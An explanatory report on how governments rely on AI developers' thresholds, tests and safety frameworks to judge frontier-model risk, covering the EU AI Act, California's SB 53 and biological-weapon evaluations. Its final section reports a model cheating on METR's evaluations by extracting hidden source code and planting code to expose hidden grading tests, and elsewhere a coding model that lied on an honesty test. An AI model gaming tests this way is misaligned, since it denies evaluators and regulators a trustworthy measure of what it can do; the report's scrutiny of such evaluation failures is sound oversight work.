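# How governments rely on AI developers and allied states to judge AI risk

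## What a government hands over when it relies on another's risk judgment

Governments have begun to judge whether advanced AI models are dangerous, and many start from the judgment of the company that built the model, a group of states that agreed a list, or an ally with better access. Ireland, which has no leading AI developer, did this in April 2026. The American company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had given it only to a restricted group of large technology companies. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed what Anthropic had published and told the public that the model was "currently unavailable for independent testing".

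The centre still said it expected new flaws to be disclosed more often, told organisations to review old and unsupported systems, and said Anthropic had acted responsibly in restricting the model. Some of this drew on the centre's own tracking of AI and hacking since 2023, but the account of what the model could do came from Anthropic alone. So the centre relied on Anthropic for one part of the risk judgment and made other parts itself.

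### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. Developers and governments use capability evaluations to find out what such a model can do. These range from exam-style questions to exercises in which specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model. An evaluation is called a self-evaluation if the developer runs it and an external evaluation if a public or private body outside the company does.

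Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the company's capability thresholds, its tests and the safeguards that each threshold triggers. A capability threshold is a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon.

Lawmakers often use a cruder measure, the compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It stands in for capability because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 166 experts with a public consultation of 45 participants. Some respondents liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. The most common complaint in the consultation, made by 25 people, was that computation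 is an imperfect proxy for risk.

Export law used control lists long before people worried about AI. A control list sets out the goods, software and technology that nobody may export without a licence. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The list describes items by their technical properties.

### Five steps, followed through one example

Concluding that a model is too dangerous to release involves naming a harm, setting a threshold, measuring the model against it, judging the safeguards and deciding what to do. Help with a biological weapon is a good example of all five steps because Anthropic has published a good deal about how it handles each one.

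"Biological weapon" could mean anything from an attack that contaminates a restaurant's food to one that starts a pandemic, so even naming the harm involves a choice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, covers chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For newly invented weapons, it refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed two thousand people would fall far short of that, though it would surely be a catastrophe for a country of five million.

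Anthropic then sets two thresholds, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons.

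Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for novices, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes, looks similar to CB-1, but it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021 and requires only that a novice could create a known threat. It doesn't mention using the weapon or how much damage it would do. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Companies also revise their thresholds. On 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it released a model called Claude Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A government that had adopted the old wording would have been left with a threshold that Anthropic no longer used.

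Measurement is the most technical part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report that came out with the model in September, gives these results for known weapons:

- On two long virology tasks, which involve planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.
- On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.
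- On a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening of DNA-synthesis companies, it met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic's mark for even "low concern" is all ten.

For new weapons, the evidence relied more on expert judgment. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It had called the same conclusion about the preceding model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than for earlier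 models.

No formula converts the scores into a verdict. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next model, released in November, had not crossed CB-2 either, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. A government that accepts Anthropic's measurement also accepts how the company weighed the results, which it could not redo from the published figures.

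A model with dangerous abilities may still be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's include classifiers (automatic filters that check exchanges as they happen), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, the company judges the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons to be low but "still not negligible". This judgment can go out of date faster than the others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it cut the blocks by about 85% to stop the filters catching harmless requests, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That may well have been the right trade, but anyone who had relied on the June safeguards now had to judge a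 different set on the same model.

The remaining step is to decide what to do about the risk. Anthropic has released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Under its own framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Anthropic's promises are partly conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company will keep at least its present level of protection at both weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do. Its more ambitious measures are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those alone.

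Anthropic decides whether to offer the model and to whom. If it releases the model, a health ministry still has to decide whether to tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, warn laboratories or add to its stocks of medicine.

### Which steps each arrangement hands over

| What the government uses | Naming the harm | Setting the line | Measuring the model or item | Judging the safeguards | Deciding what follows |
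|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's threshold | Handed over | Handed over | Kept | Partly | Kept |
| A developer's test | Kept | Partly | Handed over | Partly | Kept |
| A foreign control list | Handed over | Handed over | Kept | Kept | Partly |
| An ally's release decision | Handed over | Handed over | Handed over | Handed over | Partly |

"Kept" means the government is still free to take the step, though it may lack the means. For example, a ministry that writes a developer's threshold into its rules but has no laboratory will usually end up using the developer's test too.

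An entry is marked "partly" where the government hands over only part of that judgment. A developer's threshold normally comes with a view of which safeguards are adequate; the definition that Schuett and colleagues gave their respondents includes both abilities and adequate mitigations in a capability threshold. A developer's test has built-in cut-offs, like the 0.80 on the virology tasks, so a government that relies on the test also accepts some of the developer's judgment about where to draw the line. The developer often tests its own safeguards too. A control list determines which items need an export licence, but national officials still check whether an item fits an entry and decide whether to grant the licence.

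A government hands over the most when it relies on an ally's decision about whether to release a model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the US government's request. Other governments could still decide how to prepare at home, but the US government and OpenAI decided whether the model came out and for whom.

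### Deference, reliance, delegation and having no view

Deference means acting on another body's risk judgment without redoing it. It can be deliberate or habitual, and can cover any or all of the five steps.

Reliance is a more careful form of deference, and the idea is best developed in medicine. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) describes a regulator that gives "significant weight" to another authority's assessment when making its own decision but remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for the result. Ireland's cyber centre did roughly this with Mythos Preview when it took the measurement from Anthropic and issued guidance under its own name.

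Formal legal delegation goes further, because a law gives another body the power to make binding decisions. A government that only relies on another body's assessment can depart from it immediately, but one that has delegated the decision must change the law or take back the mandate. For example, an EU member state cannot remove an item from Annex I, the common control list in the EU's dual-use regulation, because its own experts think the item is harmless.

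A government with no view of a model's risk can look like one that is deferring to someone else's judgment, because in both cases the model goes on sale and the ministry says nothing. But a government that defers can say whose judgment it is acting on and ought to notice when that judgment changes, while a government that has neither formed a view nor adopted one has nothing to revise.

Lack of legal power is a separate problem. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued in April 2026 that no regulator could have made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview, which left government relying on a company's goodwill. Ireland's centre had no say in the release, although it had a view about it.

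### Why governments defer, and why it worries people

The most obvious reason for a government to rely on another's risk judgment is that others have the knowledge. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, start from the fact that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They defend California's approach, which trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, doubts that any single organisation can build all the expertise AI now requires.

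Expertise is of limited use without the right version of the model. For its expert exercises and its tests on known weapons, Anthropic mostly used an earlier version with the trained refusals removed, because a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. A government with an ordinary customer's account would measure the refusals along with the ability. Access can improve with time, and Techzine reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency has since obtained Mythos on terms that allow only defensive use.

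Cost and speed also favour reliance. ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* lists saving money and making better use of staff among the benefits, and few medicines regulators face products that change as quickly as AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A national assessment that took four months would have described a model that had already been replaced. Thirty countries also have little reason to run the same test on the same model, since a given version has the same capabilities in Dublin as in San Francisco and one sound measurement should serve them all.

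Whether the measurement is sound depends partly on who made it, and a developer loses money if its model turns out to be too dangerous to sell. Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54, the second-highest score. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43, though leaving it to governments alone was unpopular too (−0.42). Respondents from the private sector were also less supportive than the rest of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). But companies sometimes report against their own interest. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the highest threshold for hacking ability in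 its framework.

Even an honest judgment may fit its author's circumstances better than the reader's. The Irish centre's warning about old software, for example, matters more to a country whose hospitals run on it, and testing the model will not show this difference.

Governments can also lose access to the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", and that the company shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026), the US government was still holding back Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, while Mythos 5 was due to go to a limited group of institutions.

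The last worry is that if many governments use one test, a fault in it misleads all of them at once, and none has a second result that would expose it. Anthropic increasingly doubts that its DNA-screening test indicates much about whether the designs would work, and intends to drop it. When it updated the software behind the virology questions, the ranking of two of its older models reversed. Opus 5 had scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56, but after the update it scored 0.55 to Mythos 5's 0.59. Anthropic does not regard differences of that size as meaningful, and it is probably right, but a ministry that had seen only one set of scores could not have known how little the ranking meant.

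## How laws adopt danger thresholds written by developers

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have brought developers' safety frameworks into law. None of them defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Lawmakers decide which companies the law covers and what those companies must publish, but the companies set their own capability thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around this approach and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

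### The EU route

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, meaning that harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread widely across the Union. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

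The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model that falls below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities. A developer that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence. The Commission therefore controls which models the law covers. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private sector experts leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the other experts leaned in favour (0.79).

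Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, and leaves that to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation and completed in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

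Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory takes these steps:

1. It writes a framework that describes how it will assess and manage systemic risk.
2. It identifies the risks from its model. The Code makes four compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. For each of these it defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached.
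4. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It must leave a safety margin.
5. It compares the model with the tiers and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
6. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market.

The law firm BCLP adds that the company must reassess its framework at least once a year.

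The Code therefore leaves public authorities to name the main harms, a role a government gives up if it simply copies a company's threshold. But developers still "get to determine the level of risk they deem acceptable themselves", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code does require them to fix their risk tiers in advance, which CSET argues stops them from quietly loosening the tiers when a launch is near.

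The AI Office has grounds to object to a company's tiers after a release, though it does not approve them beforehand. A tier has to be "appropriate", and the company has to justify it. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". A company whose biological tier was much laxer than its competitors' would have trouble meeting that standard. If the Commission concludes that a company has breached its duties, it can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand safeguards or order the model off the market. A 2026 implementing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets out how the Commission gets access to models and runs fining proceedings.

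The Commission can reject a request for exemption, a weak framework and, ultimately, a model, but it cannot edit a company's risk tiers. The Act allowed it to replace the whole scheme with common rules if the Code proved inadequate, but in August 2025 it judged the Code adequate.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required the largest developers to test their models, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had complained that a fixed compute threshold would soon cover routine models and miss dangerous small ones. The Carnegie Endowment also found that later state bills put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency.

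Newsom convened a group of experts, whose findings became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, then expanded SB 53 in line with those principles, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU figure. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California defines the harm more exactly than the EU does. The law's "catastrophic risk" starts at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The harm must come about in one of a few listed ways,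 such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things:

- the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before a release
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased models against theft
- its handling of risks from models that it uses only internally.

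The company has to cover each point, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. The company could comply with a biological threshold that only an extraordinarily dangerous model would cross, provided it published the threshold and kept to it. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The company must publish a report with each new frontier model. It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it has to warn an authority of imminent danger to life. About every three months, it must also send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Breaking its own framework counts as a violation, which gives the company's voluntary thresholds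 legal force.

SB 53 also defers to the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those federal rules then meets the state's reporting duty. The clause covers only incident reporting and does not change the duty to publish a framework.

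New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027, according to Fox News. The act follows California's model but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois followed in 2026 with S.B. 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a Washington think tank, groups the three states' laws together as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

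California has since begun to develop ways to check AI developers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes two new laws. One creates government-credentialed auditors, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. In a September 2026 executive order, the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented next steps in November. Moses writes that, as of that month, California law set no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

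### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

The law lets the companies set the thresholds, so what it requires in practice depends on what they write. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for biological weapons, and the table shows their wording side by side.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (wording of April 2025) | Google DeepMind (wording of September 2025) |
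|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Create a known threat | Cause harm in set reference scenarios |
| How much help counts | "Significant" help | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Enough to add to the expected harm |
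| How bad the result must be | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated | "Severe scale" |
| Higher threshold | The model can replace world-leading specialists in developing new weapons | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make one without human help | None for these weapons |

A health ministry that asked whether a new model had crossed the biological threshold could get three different answers, all honest, because developers define that threshold differently. Google's answer, for example, depends on how much harm Google predicts in its scenarios.

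The companies have not agreed on a baseline date. OpenAI uses 2021, while for its higher threshold Anthropic suggests a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, companies could compare each model with whatever was already on the market. Every new model might then add only a little to the one before it, and none would ever cross the threshold.

California's definition of catastrophe does not closely match any of these thresholds. An attack that seriously injured 60 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far below Anthropic's higher threshold. Anthropic acknowledges the mismatch. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense in its policy and addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

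### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Words such as "significant" and "severe" leave companies considerable discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

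Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could do much better by adopting practices already in use. The gap between the median and the best existing practice was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practice reached 75%.

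The scores on risk tolerance matter most to a government that relies on these documents. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping a company improve than for holding it to account. They also note that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

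The study grades written commitments, so a careful company that writes little will do badly and a careless one could do well. It checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgment. Siméon Campos, a co-author, also led the work that supplied the standard it grades against. AI companies wrote most of their frameworks after 2023, so they are bound to compare poorly with the nuclear power industry. The grades describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and some companies have since rewritten theirs. The low marks for vagueness are the most convincing part of the study because anyone can check the quotations.

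### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, the company had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. The new version kept thresholds but turned some of the measures attached to them into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if one company paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

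In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure, but his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company can impartially measure itself against a demanding threshold it has set.

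Anthropic also changed its biological threshold. In March 2025 it added an upper threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. A revision in May 2026, which Anthropic said tracked the threat better, made CB-2 the upper threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that CB-2 covers only the replacement of scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model might help. Both could be right, because a threshold about specialists is more useful if specialists are the main obstacle, but a model that helped in some other way could now stay below it.

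Google revised a threshold for hacking in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Under the February 2025 wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly assist high-impact attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google replaced the cost requirement with one about "additional expected harm at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older test, up from 6 for earlier Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a new, harder set, which Google said it had built because it expected the old challenges to become inadequate soon.

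Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, suggest that Gemini 3 Pro may have crossed the threshold as Google first wrote it. That isn't certain, because solving 11 challenges does not prove that real attacks would cost a tenth as much. Their stronger point is that Google changed both the definition and the test before the same launch, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the new measurement was better or just more lenient.

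A company can also keep its threshold but argue that it doesn't apply. Elon Musk's company xAI had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the rule was not meant for coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI classed a coding model as "High" for hacking ability but did not apply all the safeguards that its framework appeared to require, calling the wording ambiguous. SB 53 was in force by then, so California's Attorney General could in principle have challenged that reading in court, but no independent body could rule on it before the release.

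Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to meet every legal duty. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but it doesn't explain why the binding one should be less detailed. A foreign ministry would be wrong to assume that California can enforce the detailed policy.

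### Should the company write the threshold?

Singer and colleagues defend company-written thresholds as an answer to what they call an evidence dilemma. If a legislature acts early, it may write a bad rule into law, and if it waits, people may get hurt. SB 53 requires companies to disclose the evidence behind their own precautions so that governments can write better rules later. AEI agrees that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The field is small. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives the companies' reports.

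The objection is that a company can rewrite a rule that interferes with selling its model. Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues seem to share this worry. They disliked having companies alone set thresholds, and disliked it nearly as much (−1.03) with a promise that governments would eventually take over. Of all 98 statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Only 166 of the 379 people invited took part, and they answered in autumn 2024, before SB 53 existed, so they were judging the general idea and not any of these laws.

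The revisions support each side on a different point. Some needed technical knowledge that no legislature has. Google was right that a test that models nearly always pass provides little information. Since February 2026, Anthropic has twice reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, before a parliament would have finished debating the first version. It admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

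That research threshold is also the best evidence against the view that companies always rewrite their thresholds to avoid meeting them. In July Anthropic made it harder to cross in one respect, by ruling out cases where AI tools merely kept overall progress from slowing. In November it announced that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the announcement came in an investor filing and rested on what the company expected of future models, while a test report dated one day earlier put its newest model below the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a regulator that relied on the test report alone would have missed the announcement, which was more important. Later that month the company delayed its next advanced model by six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier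 model to address security*).

A developer's published rules can also bring its failures to light. Anthropic's policy requires it to report any notable departure from the safeguards it has described. In August 2026 the company disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The disclosure was candid, but it also means that governments that had relied on the company's account of those safeguards had been wrong for most of a year.

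The February rewrite is different because Anthropic's reason concerned competitors, not superior knowledge of the technology. The company was deciding how much risk to reduce alone when others might not follow, and an expert on language models has no special authority on that question. The present laws defer to developers both on wording a threshold so that somebody can test it, where the case for deferring is good, and on how much risk the public should bear, where it is weak.

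These laws also rely more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. According to Mondaq, the 2025 California report had already warned that much of the industry's transparency was performative. A $1 million fine is also unlikely to change much for a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion in early 2026.

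### Legal limits on handing discretion to private bodies

Courts have long worried about public authorities handing their discretion to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the whole industry, including competitors who disagreed. SB 53 avoids that problem because each developer writes rules only for itself. The court has also been more permissive where a public body stays in charge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a scheme in which a private company does the calculations behind a telecoms charge, because the regulator supervises the company and makes the final decision.

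The European equivalent is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The Court of Justice held that a European authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under strict supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. Choosing how much biological risk is acceptable looks more like making policy than carrying it out. The Commission could argue that it has delegated nothing, because it judged the Code adequate, can find a signatory's framework insufficient and can remove a model from the market. That argument becomes weaker the longer the Commission accepts every risk tier that signatories submit.

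Accounting is one model for using private expertise within such limits. Gallagher notes that a private non-profit board writes American accounting standards under the oversight of a federal regulator, and that no company writes the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and competing private bodies that it licenses would work out how to achieve them.

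Anthropic itself no longer argues that developers should have the final say. In its policy, it says that third parties should probably decide which companies must make a case for the safety of their systems, and which cases are good enough. It also asks countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, so that developers can't gravitate towards whichever government requires the least. Anthropic's chief executive calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and for evaluators who work inside the companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

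## How developers' own tests reach regulators, and where they fail

The companies that write the thresholds also run most of the tests that show whether a model has crossed them. Regulators usually receive the conclusion and part of the evidence in the developer's system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good example to follow in full because outsiders have examined its reasoning closely.

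### From the first task to "falls short"

Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, the company's threshold for models that could replace the rare specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can safely ask a model to develop such a weapon and then try it out, so the company tests skills that a weapons programme would need. In one automated test, the model has to analyse and design RNA sequences.

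The company then has to draw out as much of the model's ability as it can, which specialists call elicitation. On the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor for calculations and a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic compared it with people who were told to spend at most two or three hours on the task.

That looks fair in terms of time, but *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding, compares the costs instead. A million tokens cost about $50, while Anthropic pays scientists in this field the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when given longer to work, so Mythos 5.1 may be better at this task than its score suggests. Anthropic could largely resolve this by publishing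 scores at several budgets. If the score stopped rising well before the limit, a bigger budget would probably make little difference.

The expert exercises mattered more in the end. The reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part, so one expert with a different view could change the result. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz mentions some of the biology reviewers disputed that the new model was more capable than Mythos 5, though he still assumes it was.

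Anthropic made the final determination itself. It had given outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but it disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers found this omission "highly concerning", though they agreed, based on the public evidence, that the model probably does not cross the threshold.

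| Stage | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Whether the skills tested matter for making a weapon | The full content of the tasks |
| Drawing out ability | The stated budget of time and tokens | Whether a bigger budget would have raised the score |
| Comparison group | The time limit for the human participants | How skilled and motivated they were |
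| Cut-off | Whether a score is above the published mark | Whether the mark is in the right place |
| Expert judgment | The published ratings | The work that the experts rated |
| Sign-off | The conclusion and Anthropic's stated confidence in it | The internal discussion before it |

To shrink the right-hand column without publishing anything dangerous, the reviewers suggest that an outside assessor see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask the company follow-up questions and then publish a conclusion. Their model is a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

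A government that reads only a developer's conclusion can miss important information, even when the conclusion is sound. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but it also thought that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A health ministry that noted only the threshold result would have missed the more useful finding.

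### Where the measurements fail

Completing a dangerous task in a test is good evidence that a model has the ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because somebody may later get more out of the same model with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. Governments mostly rely on the weaker kind of evidence, because before a release they want assurance that the model can't do something. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning the best available methods of drawing out what a model can do. This should rule out careless testing, but a failed attempt still doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

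A test also loses its value once models pass nearly all of it, as happened with Google's older hacking test. Models at first scored zero on the harder replacement, which didn't show how close they came to passing.

Test results are even harder to interpret when models cheat. METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculates its "50% time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A four-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

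GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests, and METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests used for grading. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

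| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer, the model scored roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard method. The most generous count would put it far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its standard method is reasonable for measuring ordinary programming, but it gives no credit for finding a way into hidden files, which is arguably a hacking skill.

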